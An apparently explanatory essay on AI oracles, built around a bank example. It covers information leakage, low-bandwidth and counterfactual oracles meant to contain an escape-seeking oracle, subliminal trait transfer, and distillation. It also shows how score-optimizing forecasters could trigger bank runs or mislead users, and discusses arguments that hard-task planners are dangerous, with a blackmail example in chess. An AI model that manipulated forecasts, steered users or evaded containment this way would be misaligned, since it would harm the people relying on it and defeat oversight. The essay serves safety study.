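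Software and some engineering lie in between, because people can state many of their requirements exactly, but seldom all of them. An engineer might one day get a checked proof that Wentworth's generator produces the promised power within the known laws of physics. Even a flawless proof would not show whether the design also makes a good bomb, unless somebody had thought to include that in the statement being proved.

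## What information leaves with an answer

A checked proof that the bank's payments stay under their daily ceiling can be correct and still reveal whom the bank pays. Similarly, a director who judges plans perfectly may not notice what a plan reveals to its readers.

The idea that an answer is harmless by itself resembles the programming concept of a pure function. A pure function always returns the same value for the same inputs and has no side effects, meaning it changes nothing outside itself. A function that adds sales tax to a price is pure if it only returns the total, but not if it also saves the price in a file. A planner that takes a question and some data and returns only text looks similar, so its answer might be called a pure output.

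The analogy fails because people read the answer, and the definition of a pure function doesn't cover what they learn from it. Nor does it cover the time and electricity used by the calculation. Even the sales tax function uses both, and somebody with access to the machine may be able to measure them. If a planner takes longer over borrowers in trouble, the delay reveals something about a borrower even to someone who hasn't seen the answer. Programmers can ignore this when they are checking that a total is right, but not when they want to keep the price secret.

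### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data, as the bank might run an outside firm's program on its loan files. Operating systems could already stop such a program from opening files the customer hadn't granted it. The harder task, which Lampson called the confinement problem, was to stop it from passing the granted data to the program's owner. He pointed out that such a leak usually leaves no sign, whereas a program that does its job badly leaves wrong results as evidence.

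Lampson found three kinds of channel. A program can leave data in storage, such as a file that its owner opens later. It can use a legitimate channel, such as the bill for its services, which the owner has to see. Or it can use a covert channel, which nobody intended for communication, such as its effect on the speed of the computer.

Lampson estimated that restricting the form of the bill would reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". To eliminate the leak, the customer would have to set the bill, as in a purchase order, along with everything else outsiders can observe about the program. The operating system might have to slow the program down. This could take a lot of resources, so he suggested that customers who can accept some leakage might limit the amount instead.

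A confined program must also keep no information between one use and the next. AI assistants that keep notes on earlier conversations break this rule. If the finance director discusses redundancies with the bank's system on Monday, the notes may affect the answers a branch manager gets on Tuesday.

### A recommendation that reveals a secret

In Lampson's problem the answer goes back to the customer, who already owns the data. The bank's memo goes to branch managers, who may not see the credit committee's file. The bank could delete the sentence about the borrower who is about to default, but the recommendation may still depend on the file. Suppose that, with everything else equal, the system writes one of these two lines:

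Borrower sound: "Keep the Harbour Street branch open."  
Borrower about to default: "Close the Harbour Street branch."

Neither recommendation mentions the borrower. But a manager who knows the branch is otherwise doing well can infer from an order to close it that something is wrong, and may guess what it is.

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced a rule that excludes such leaks, called non-interference. In a simple form, let x be the information that the managers may have, s the secret, and M(x, s) the memo they receive. The rule requires

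M(x, s) = M(x, s′)

for every x and every two possible secrets s and s′. If changing the secret can change the memo, the memo leaks. The rule compares different runs, which is why a gate that watches only one run can't enforce it exactly. According to SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, it has worked well as a formal basis for military systems that hold data at several levels of secrecy.

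Non-interference is a demanding rule for a planner. The system would have to write the managers' memo as if it had never seen the file, ignoring what may be the best reason for closing the branch. A recommendation that reflects the file will reveal something about it, though the bank can limit how much.

### Counting the bits

One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice among n answers carries at most log₂ n bits. If the system must choose one of 20 permitted answers, each choice carries at most about 4.3 bits, and 100 choices carry at most about 432.

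A 500-word page of ordinary prose carries roughly 3,000 bits, about seven times as much as the 100 restricted answers. The page has about 3,000 characters, and English carries roughly one bit per character because a reader can guess most letters from the ones before them. If the system could fill the page with any string of letters and spaces, the limit would be above 14,000 bits.

These figures are upper limits on what an answer can reveal. A page that only repeats the bank's published accounts, for example, reveals no secrets. But some secrets are as small as one bit, such as whether a particular borrower is about to default, and a single choice between two answers is enough to leak them. Identifying one borrower among 1,000 takes about 10 bits. One choice from 20 answers can't carry that much, but three choices can, because they allow 8,000 combinations. A limit on bits therefore protects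 a customer database much better than it protects a yes-or-no secret.

The limit also has to cover everything the reader can observe. If an answer could arrive at any of eight distinguishable times, the timing could add another three bits.

### An oracle with a short list of answers

Limiting the number of bits in an answer can also protect readers from manipulation. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume a worst case in which an oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape, and could write at least one message that would eventually lead to its release. Their "low-bandwidth oracle" can't send that message because it can only choose from a list of answers that people have judged safe. The most restrictive list is "yes" and "no". To allow more varied answers, people could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones.

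In one of their examples, the list L contains companies, and the question is which company's shares will do best over the next week. If the oracle's choice turns out to rank in place r, its reward is

(|L| − r) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies on the list. The best company earns the oracle 1 and the worst earns it 0. The reward must depend only on the current answer. An oracle that could also gain from later events might give a series of answers that are safe one by one but dangerous together.

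This makes larger questions difficult. Suppose people are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask two oracles for half of the answer each, which is safe if they can check the first half before they ask for the second. Otherwise, the oracles might cooperate to deliver a dangerous 10-bit message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that divide into small parts, each of which people can check before going on. A plan to rescue a bank doesn't divide this way, because nobody can confirm that half of it is right.

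Some answers are hard to grade even afterwards. If the oracle picks one research project from a list, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding that project and another chosen at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice did. That could work for research grants, but the bank can't try two rescue plans separately and compare the results.

The main drawback is that people have to write the list. The system can't explain its choice or propose a plan that nobody has thought of, and finding such plans is a large part of the case for free planning. A short list may still be useful. In the selection model used earlier for the director's judgment, the best of 20 plans is worth about 1.9 on average, compared with 3.24 for the best of 1,000. Identifying the best of 1,000 takes 10 bits. An honest and accurate oracle could identify the best of 20 with 4.3 bits and still provide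 more than half the value.

### Preferences that pass through numbers

The credit committee's file is confidential input that the bank gave the system to get a plan. Answers can also carry information about the model that wrote them, including its abilities and traits, such as a liking for cats. Branch managers don't pick up those traits by reading a memo, but another model may if developers train it on the text.

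In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that this can happen even when the text has nothing to do with the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of their experiment, which later experiments have largely copied. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply containing anything but numbers. They then train a second model, the student, on the remaining lists and ask it for its favourite animal. Although the student never saw the instruction about cats, it often names cats more than it did before training.

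In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on 100,000 lists of numbers from each teacher. When asked which animal they loved, students of a cat-loving teacher named a cat in 42 percent of their answers, compared with 8 percent for the original model. Students whose teacher had been told to hate cats also named a cat 39 percent of the time, so the numbers here conveyed the topic but not the teacher's attitude to it. The attitude mattered more for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite 65 percent of the time if the teacher loved it and 3 percent if the teacher hated it.

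The effect also appeared in generated images. When Amjith and colleagues used student models to interpret the prompts for an image generator, a student of a teacher model that favored owls made owls 7.9 percentage points more common in pictures of "a creature of the night". Students may also pick up traits related to the teacher's, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026).

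The main condition is that teacher and student come from the same model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is most consistent in that case. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Telling a model that it loves cats shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, and training a student on the numbers it then produces shifts the student in nearly the same direction. A different model represents cats differently, so the same numbers don't have this effect on it. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it produced the numbers, the effect on the student almost disappeared.

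The patterns in the numbers probably have no meaning in themselves. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) added random noise to a model's weights, the numerical settings it learns in training, and used the same noisy model as both teacher and student. If the patterns came from meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives, the noise should have weakened the effect. Instead, it made the effect 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. Earlier experiments had found that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal.

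Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They studied LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small addition to a model and leaving its original weights unchanged. In one set-up, a student named wolves in up to 50.4 percent of its answers, compared with 8.9 percent before training. When the researchers removed the model's standard opening instruction, the figure fell to about 13 percent. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. Using a different opening instruction in both training and testing raised the figure to 97.9 percent.

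Studies disagree even about which models show the effect. Nief and colleagues found none in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe found a very strong effect in the same model. Cloud and colleagues got reliable results with OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't publish how its service trains them, so outsiders can't tell whether the same limits apply.

In these experiments, the trait passed even though the researchers had removed every word and nothing suggests that a teacher was trying to send a message. Inspecting the content of an answer may therefore not reveal everything it carries. The risk is greatest for a developer that trains a new model on the output of an earlier one with the same origin. Starting from an unrelated model or paraphrasing the training text should reduce it.

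### Copying a model's abilities

Training one model on another's output is called distillation. Developers commonly use it to make smaller and cheaper models. It also works between unrelated models, because worked solutions and finished programs show explicitly how to do a task.

A September 2026 advisory from three US security agencies, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three other companies of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. One billion tokens is about 750 million words, or 1.5 million pages of 500 words. At 3,000 bits a page, that is about ten million times what 100 choices from a list of 20 could carry.

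The abilities the agencies list include coding, legal work and creative writing. Requests for these look like ordinary business, so a gate that judged answers one at a time would usually have no reason to refuse. The problem lies in the answers taken together, as it did with the five transfers of 9,000 euros.

How much distillation contributed to the Chinese companies' progress is disputed. The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of those companies' strategy. But the amount of text the companies collected doesn't show how much it improved their models. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained through distillation.

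Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, which describe increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. One US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors. Even by their account, answers alone convey a useful part of a model's ability.

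Reuters also notes that distillation is legal and common elsewhere. The agencies accept that it is a legitimate technique, but object to companies getting around access restrictions and breaking the American developers' terms of use. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that borrowing goes both ways, since prominent American developers build products on Chinese open models. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the Chinese developers released those models for others to use.

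### Defences and their costs

Labels on data, like those in Parallax, can keep a sentence in the credit committee's file from reaching the managers' memo. But to stop the Harbour Street recommendation from leaking, the label would have to cover everything that depended on the file. That would restrict the whole memo, and the managers couldn't receive their instructions. Someone could read the memo and then remove the label, but they would have to judge what the managers might infer from it. These labels also don't protect a model's traits or abilities, which don't come from a labelled file.

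Permitting fewer answers limits all three kinds of leak, but the bank loses explanations and unexpected plans. A commercial chatbot with 20 possible answers would have few customers. Its developer could instead limit how much each customer may ask, without changing the answers. That limit would mostly burden heavy users with honest purposes, and a company with many accounts could still collect many answers.

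Controlling who reads an answer preserves its quality for the people who get it. The bank could send the full memo to the director alone and give each manager a single instruction. But managers who don't know the reasons are less able to notice a mistake, such as a plan that sends customers along a road that floods every winter. OpenAI's users have a similar problem because they can't see its models' reasoning. Access rules are also hard to enforce. The agencies describe a grey market of intermediaries that get around regional restrictions and make requests harder to trace.

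The agencies recommend that AI companies look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter answers to suspected distillers so the text is less useful for training. If a company mistook the bank for a distiller, the director might receive a worse rescue plan without knowing the company had altered it.

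## Answers that change what they describe

Customers who believe the bank's forecast that they will withdraw a fifth of their deposits by the spring may move their savings and help make it true. The forecast can have this effect even though it contains no secret or recommendation.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank judges that a loan applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Performative predictions can also prevent the predicted outcome, as when drivers avoid a road because a traffic service has predicted a jam there.

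Economists worried about this long before machine learning. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later survey of the field, Oskar Morgenstern thought it invalidated economic forecasts altogether, since any forecast with enough authority would change what people did. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, credits Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, with a reply in 1954. Let p be the published probability that a bank will fail, and f(p) the probability of failure once people have read the forecast. A forecast is self-consistent if

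f(p) = p,

so that it is still accurate after publication. At least one such forecast exists whenever f is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps.

If people's response to a forecast changes abruptly at some threshold, there may be no forecast that stays accurate once they read it. Suppose regulators rescue a bank only if the forecast puts its risk of failure at one half or more. A rescue cuts the risk to 0.05, and without one it stays at 0.97. Every forecast the regulators could read is then wrong, because those of at least one half are too high and the rest are too low.

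### Two accurate forecasts for one bank

Now suppose there is no rescue and depositors panic instead. The bank fails with probability 0.05 if the published forecast is below one half, and with probability 0.97 otherwise. Both 0.05 and 0.97 are then accurate forecasts.

A common way to grade forecasts is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where failure counts as 1 and survival as 0. An accurate forecast q has an expected penalty of

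q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q² = q(1 − q).

This is 0.0475 for a forecast of 0.05 and 0.0291 for a forecast of 0.97. An oracle that accounts for its own influence and optimizes for the best score would therefore announce the failure and so cause it. Its record would look excellent, because about 97 of every 100 such banks would fail, as forecast.

The oracle gains nothing from the failure itself. The Brier score gives a lower expected penalty to whichever accurate forecast is further from one half, because the outcome is then easier to predict. If calm depositors kept the risk down to 0.02, the expected penalty for announcing 0.02 would be 0.0196, so the same oracle would choose that forecast and the bank would probably survive.

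An oracle of this kind may not even be honest. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper's AI system that predicts a bank run, with

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 each have an expected Brier penalty of 0.09. Announcing that a run is certain has an expected penalty of only 0.054, although the real probability of a run would then be 0.946. The best-scoring forecast therefore encourages a run and also overstates its probability.

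Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent unless it lies at an extreme such as 0 or 1. For questions with two possible outcomes, a specially designed score can make the error arbitrarily small, but it makes accuracy matter enormously more for some probabilities than for others. With three or more outcomes, no score can make the error arbitrarily small.

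### Whether training produces such an oracle

The bank calculation assumes that the oracle takes f into account when it chooses a forecast, but the theory behind scores such as Brier's assumes there is no f. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, quote a 1956 paper by McCarthy that states this condition explicitly, and note that most later work on scoring makes the same assumption.

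Ordinary training on historical data does not reward a model for exploiting its influence, because its predictions never affected that data. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) concludes that how the model behaves once people start acting on its predictions depends on how it generalises from that data.

If developers keep retraining a model on new data, its predictions affect what it learns from, but the model still need not choose between outcomes. Suppose a model forecasts the probability of failure for many similar banks, and each year its developer retrains it to match the previous year's failure rate. If the forecast starts at 0.2, depositors stay calm, 5 percent of the banks fail, and the forecast settles at 0.05. If it starts at 0.6, 97 percent fail and it settles at 0.97. The result depends on the starting forecast, and the model never compares the two outcomes. In the example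 with the regulators, the forecast never settles, because each year's forecast prompts the response that makes it wrong.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a stable model if errors are penalised in a suitable way and small changes in the model change people's behaviour only slightly. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that accurate predictions can always be found efficiently, however predictions influence events, but that they are often undesirable. The forecast of 0.97, for example, is accurate but undesirable.

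Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learning systems exploit their influence when nobody intends them to. In one test, a system repeatedly predicted two random numbers that averaged zero, so its best prediction for each was zero. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one number, the other stopped varying in the next round and became trivial to predict. Systems trained by ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its current error, almost never learned to do this.

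The result changed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. This process copied learners that had made their own future easier, and with large populations the behavior often spread.

Another test was a game in which a selfish move earned a higher immediate reward but reduced the next one. The researchers set the learner to count only immediate rewards, so it should have made selfish moves. Under Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each move, the learner cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs, even without a population. It usually repeated its previous move, so cooperation tended to coincide with high rewards, and Q-learning attributed those rewards to cooperating.

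Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service whose recommendations changed its readers. Learners trained with population-based training predicted clicks more accurately, but they also shifted readers' interests further. The researchers tried to remove the incentive by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked well in the small tests but not in the news simulation. The simulation shows that a change in training method can amplify the influence on readers, but it can't show how strong that influence is in a real service, because the researchers built it into the simulation.

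*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists other routes to the same behaviour, including a model that searches over possible predictions for the one with the best expected score, and competition between firms. The paper is mainly about advice on decisions. Suppose the bank asks how likely each of two rescue plans is to succeed, and the true chances are 50 and 25 percent. The bank will carry out the more promising plan, and the oracle's score depends only on its forecast for that plan. If the oracle is honest, the bank picks the 50 percent plan and the expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If the oracle claims that this plan has only a 20 percent chance, the bank picks the worse one, and the expected penalty falls to 0.1875 because that plan's outcome is easier to predict.

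Hudson trained small models on choices of this kind and deliberately rewarded them for their influence on the choice. The models steered the simulated user towards predictable options and left the user worse off than models trained by his alternative method did. That method subtracts a rival's score from each forecaster's own. If a choice makes prediction easier, it helps both forecasters equally, so neither gains by steering the user. The method also removed most of the steering from models that had already learned it. The experiments used only eight options and eight outcomes, and the theory assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities.

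### Rewarding only unread answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle restricts what an answer can contain. Their counterfactual oracle can give answers of any length, but it earns a reward only for answers that nobody reads.

People ask it about some quantity F that they can later measure, and it produces an answer o. A random event E, which they call an erasure, then happens with a small probability. If it happens, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system records it, waits for the true value of F, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets nothing and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke write the reward as

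R = I_E · S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. S is a score, such as −(F − o)², whose average is highest when o equals the expected value of F.

The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. An unread answer can't affect F, so the best the oracle can do is report the value that F would be expected to have if nobody saw the answer. This argument requires that the oracle can't tamper with the automatic system that grades it.

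At the bank, F is 1 for failure and 0 for survival. Suppose one answer in a hundred goes unread, and that without a forecast the bank fails with probability 0.05. If the oracle announces 0.97 and people read it, the bank probably collapses and the oracle receives zero reward. If nobody reads it, the bank probably survives, and the expected penalty is 0.894, compared with 0.0475 for an answer of 0.05. The oracle therefore answers 0.05. Depositors read this and stay calm, and the forecast is accurate for them too.

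This works less well for a weaker bank. Suppose the probability of failure without a forecast is 0.6. The oracle correctly reports 0.6. Because that is above one half, depositors run, and the probability rises to 0.97. The design removes the oracle's incentive to cause a run, but its answer can still cause one.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a prediction changed the profit to 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the prediction. If a company would otherwise have made a profit of 6, publishing a prediction of 6 raised the profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for unread predictions but not for published ones.

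Heitzig objects that a counterfactual answer "describes the wrong world", since anyone who has read it knows that its premise is false. This matters to depositors deciding whether to leave their money in the bank, but it matters less for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. A regulator would want to know what would happen to the bank if nobody intervened, which is close to what a counterfactual oracle reports.

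The design has other limits:

- **Single episodes.** As with the low-bandwidth oracle, the reward must depend only on the current answer. Otherwise the oracle could announce a failure today so that next month's question about the same bank would be easy.
- **Several oracles.** If an answer goes unread and people put the same question to a second oracle, the first may anticipate this. It would then predict a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer, and the influence returns.
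- **Questions that nobody can score unread.** Armstrong and O'Rourke's example is whether a medical treatment will work. If the answer is erased, somebody still has to test the treatment, or there is no result to grade.

The last of these rules out the finance director's original question. To grade an unread plan for cutting losses, somebody would have to carry it out, which usually means reading it. A bank could use a counterfactual oracle to forecast its deposits, and perhaps the results of plans its managers had already written.

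### Choosing between true answers

Bengio and colleagues respond to the general worry by arguing that an oracle judged only by truth doesn't choose the consequences of its answers. Consequence invariance keeps the effects of answers out of the training of Scientist AI's Predictor, so the Predictor can forecast the effects of publishing 0.97 without having any incentive to bring them about. The rule also forbids developers from choosing between versions of the Predictor by their accuracy after release, which is the kind of selection that spread the trick in Krueger's experiments.

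The reply deals with the oracle's motives but leaves open which forecast the bank should publish, since either 0.05 or 0.97 would prove accurate. Bengio and colleagues leave that choice to the code around the Predictor, which follows written criteria, such as preferring the answer with less predicted harm. If no answer is self-consistent, the code can pick one that comes close. At the bank, the code would publish 0.05. This seems the right choice, but the system would then be choosing the bank's outcome as well as describing it. People can read the criteria, which is an advantage over the score-seeking oracle.

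Heitzig wants to remove the oracle's choice of answer. In his example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and investors will read the answer. Either 0.1 or 0.9 would become the true probability if the oracle announced it. His oracle would instead report a set of probabilities fixed by a mathematical rule, leaving it nothing to choose. One version of the rule leaves out 0.9, because people who started with no forecast would never arrive at it. A more even-handed version reports everything from 0.1 to 0.9, which tells the founder very little.

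Another option is to say nothing, but silence can also change events. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI system that advises a defender in public while an attacker listens. Its main theorem is that, in a broad class of conflicts, advice that always lets the defender work out the best defence also lets an equally capable attacker work out the best attack. In a short discussion of whether anyone could build such an oracle, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues add that its advice might change the situation it was based on. If the advice lets an apparent defender sabotage the attacker, the two have swapped roles, and it is no longer clear whom the oracle should help. They raise this difficulty but don't prove anything about it. They also doubt that an oracle would stay the only one. If they are right, the counterfactual design's problem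 with several oracles would be hard to avoid.

One of their smaller results applies more directly to the bank. A defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker doesn't know which. Without an oracle, the attacker makes a minor attack and the defender's payoff is 2. The example then adds an oracle that knows the defender's strength, can prove it publicly, and aims to help the defender. The oracle reveals this whenever the defender is strong, which prevents any attack and gives the defender a payoff of 3. The attacker therefore takes silence to mean weakness and attacks in force, which gives the defender −10. The defender's average payoff falls to −3.5.

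Depositors could reason the same way. If an oracle regularly publishes reassuring forecasts about sound banks, depositors will notice when it publishes none about theirs. Scientist AI's gate would not necessarily help. If answering and staying silent would both start a run, answering adds almost no harm, so the gate lets the answer through. In Mattsson and colleagues' example, the defender would do better if the oracle could commit in advance to revealing nothing. For banks, that would mean a rule against publishing forecasts about any individual bank, even a sound one.

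## The argument that the danger is in the plan

Some researchers argue that a plan for a hard enough task is dangerous in itself, even if the planner is honest and has no goals of its own, and even if a person carries it out.

Yudkowsky defended this view in his 2021 conversation with Ngo. Ngo suspected that an AI system that solves intellectual problems would be safer than one that tries to achieve things in the world. Yudkowsky answered that every output has effects in the world, whatever the programmers call the task. He also said that a planner that works only on hypothetical problems may be one command away from danger.

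Rob Bensinger gave a starker version in 2023, in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute). He imagines drawing a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, weighted by length, knowing only that it would achieve something far beyond present human ability, such as a software copy of a human brain that runs faster than the original. If somebody pressed a button that carried out the plan, he thinks it would very probably kill everyone. Reaching such a goal takes knowledge and technology that could do great damage in other ways. The plan is also more likely to work if it gathers resources and removes threats, which endangers people because they use resources and can get in the way.

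Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, applied similar reasoning to an oracle asked for a plan to cure cancer in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a 2022 dialogue based on a conversation with Wentworth. Wentworth's character says that most possible plans fail, that most working plans involve gaining power, and that most ways of gaining power are bad for people. He thinks choosing the plan is the hard part, so the difficulty remains even if the oracle never acts.

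As a series of premises, the argument runs:

1. A hard goal needs a plan that steers many events.
2. Most plans that do this contain instrumental strategies, meaning steps that are useful for almost any goal, such as gaining resources or avoiding interference.
3. A search for plans that work does not by itself prefer harmless ones.
4. Carrying out what the search finds is therefore dangerous, whoever does so and whatever the planner wants.

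Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Raemon didn't set out the argument in quite this form, and Yudkowsky asked readers not to reduce his side of the conversation to one main idea. But people who reject the conclusion usually reject one particular premise, and they don't all reject the same one.

### How hard is hard enough

In a comment on Raemon's dialogue, Ngo replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, including beating a grandmaster at chess, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, proving the Riemann hypothesis (a conjecture about prime numbers), founding a billion-dollar company, and taking over the galaxy. He thought the argument clearly failed for chess, very likely failed for the poem, and probably failed for the Riemann hypothesis, but he was willing to accept it for taking over the galaxy. Since the argument's wording is otherwise the same for every task, something else has to determine which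 tasks are dangerous, and he didn't see why curing cancer would be one of them.

One reply was that danger depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the rest of the world. A chess program can search and output only chess moves, and its programmers can describe the whole game to it. Another commenter imagined a planner that, unlike a chess program, knew about life outside the game. Its surest plan for beating a grandmaster might begin by telling the player to ask him how his trip to Madrid went, so that the grandmaster would realise somebody knew about his affair and lose as gracefully as he could.

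A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of Ngo's examples, appeared in November 2026 and was made with AI. This supports his guess that people could get this result without a disaster. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky, who had said in 2021 that a fairly shallow system might prove a theorem just beyond human reach by memorising a vast number of proof patterns and searching very deeply. He said he would immediately switch to working on such a proof if it could save the world by itself, but he knew of none that could. Curing a disease, by contrast, takes guesses about how the real world works and usually experiments to test them, and choosing an experiment for what it will reveal is already a kind of planning.

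Yudkowsky and Ngo disagreed most about how closely abilities are connected. Yudkowsky said that hoping for a brilliant but harmless scientist was like hoping for a system that drives red cars superbly but can't drive blue ones. Ngo replied that evolution had shaped people to survive and compete but hardly at all to do science, so it should be easier to build a machine that matches Einstein at science than one that matches people at seizing power. He cited GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that could do some reasoning but showed little sign of pursuing goals.

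Developers have since turned language models into agents such as Claude Code, which suggests that reasoning and acting are more closely related than they seemed with GPT-3. But the developers deliberately trained the models for that work, so their success doesn't show that an ability to pursue goals would have appeared without that training.

### Thirty experiments

If hard goals take plans that steer many events, people may be unable to read the whole plan before anyone acts on it. Suppose a plan to cure a disease involves 30 experiments, each with a yes-or-no result, and the right next step depends on all the results so far. A complete plan then needs a branch for every combination of results:

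2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824.

With 50 branches on a page, the plan would fill more than 21 million pages. The planner would also have to work out what each combination meant, although only one would occur.

Soares made this point in a long comment on Raemon's dialogue. A plan becomes short enough to write down if it includes what he called a reasoner, something that can take in results and decide what to do next. The plan can then call for the experiments and leave the reasoner to work out what follows from them. Soares thought that an oracle given a hard enough task could respond in only four ways. It could report that it found no plan, or run out of time or memory, and either response would be useless. It could return a plan that puts a reasoner to work, and the plan's safety would then depend on whether that reasoner is safe. Or it could ask to see each result as it comes in and then propose one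 more step. The oracle would then be the reasoner itself, and Soares thought that calling it an "oracle" only made people feel better about it.

Other commenters tested the claim on chess, which is far simpler than medicine or banking. They asked whether an oracle could write a book that would let a beginner beat the world's best player, Magnus Carlsen. One of them looked for openings in which Black's replies are nearly forced. In the best line they found, each reply was the usual one between 55 and 100 percent of the time, and only about 20 percent of games would follow all six moves. Even if Carlsen made the expected reply 98 percent of the time, a line of 40 moves would be played out in only 45 percent of games. The commenter who had defended forcing lines gave up on them.

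Soares allowed for exceptions, and thought it plausible that a huge amount of fast trial and error could cure cancer without any clever decisions. The reasoner can also be a person, or a person working with the planner. The scientists who carried out GPT-5's DNA experiments, for instance, could have stopped after any round. The bank could work this way too, closing three branches, watching what happens to deposits, and asking again. The director would then read a series of short plans instead of one impossibly long one, but would have to judge each without knowing where the series was heading. Reasonable steps can add up to something nobody would have approved, as with the five transfers of 9,000 euros.

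A planner with no goals is also less reassuring if its plans can use a reasoner. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* argues that in a large world that keeps upsetting plans, a system reaches distant targets by persistently finding new ways towards them. The essay defines wanting behaviourally, as this kind of persistence. Something like Bengio's Predictor might want nothing and still, when the code around it requested a plan, help to produce one that runs a very persistent reasoner.

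### What "most plans" means

Instrumental strategies are often harmless. A bank that holds extra cash and stays on good terms with its regulator is gaining resources and avoiding interference. For premise 2 to support the conclusion, most plans that work would have to take such strategies far enough to hurt people. That is plausible for a plan to conquer the galaxy, but much less plausible for a plan to stop losing money.

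"Most" also requires a way of counting. There are infinitely many possible plans, so drawing one at random means giving some plans more weight than others, and a commenter on Raemon's dialogue pointed out that the weights will favour simple plans. Suppose each extra bit of length halves a plan's weight. "Build a powerful optimizer and give it the job" is a short plan. A plan that spells out every step the optimizer would have taken might easily be 100 bits longer, which would reduce its weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Such a draw will mostly produce plans that hand the task to something powerful, largely because of this weighting.

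The danger also depends on the form the plan takes. Another commenter compared two kinds of cancer treatment. If the planner can output only a mixture of chemicals to inject into a patient, a plan to seize power would have to include tiny working robots in the mixture. Ordinary drugs are far simpler, and a typical bad answer would kill the patient along with the cancer. If the planner outputs a program to run on a server, the program needs a lot of influence before it can treat anybody, and gaining more is a small step. At the bank, a payment schedule leaves much less room for a dangerous plan than a memo that can recommend anything.

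The strongest objection to premise 2 is that a trained planner produces the kinds of plans its training favoured, not random ones. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticised a different counting argument on these grounds in 2024. That argument concluded that trained models will probably scheme against their developers, because so many possible goals would lead to scheming. They observed that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never learn anything general.

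Suppose a network has learned the right answers to 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to answer the other 100, and only one of them is entirely right. If all of these were equally likely, the network should do no better than chance on those questions. Real networks often do much better, because training doesn't choose among the possibilities at random.

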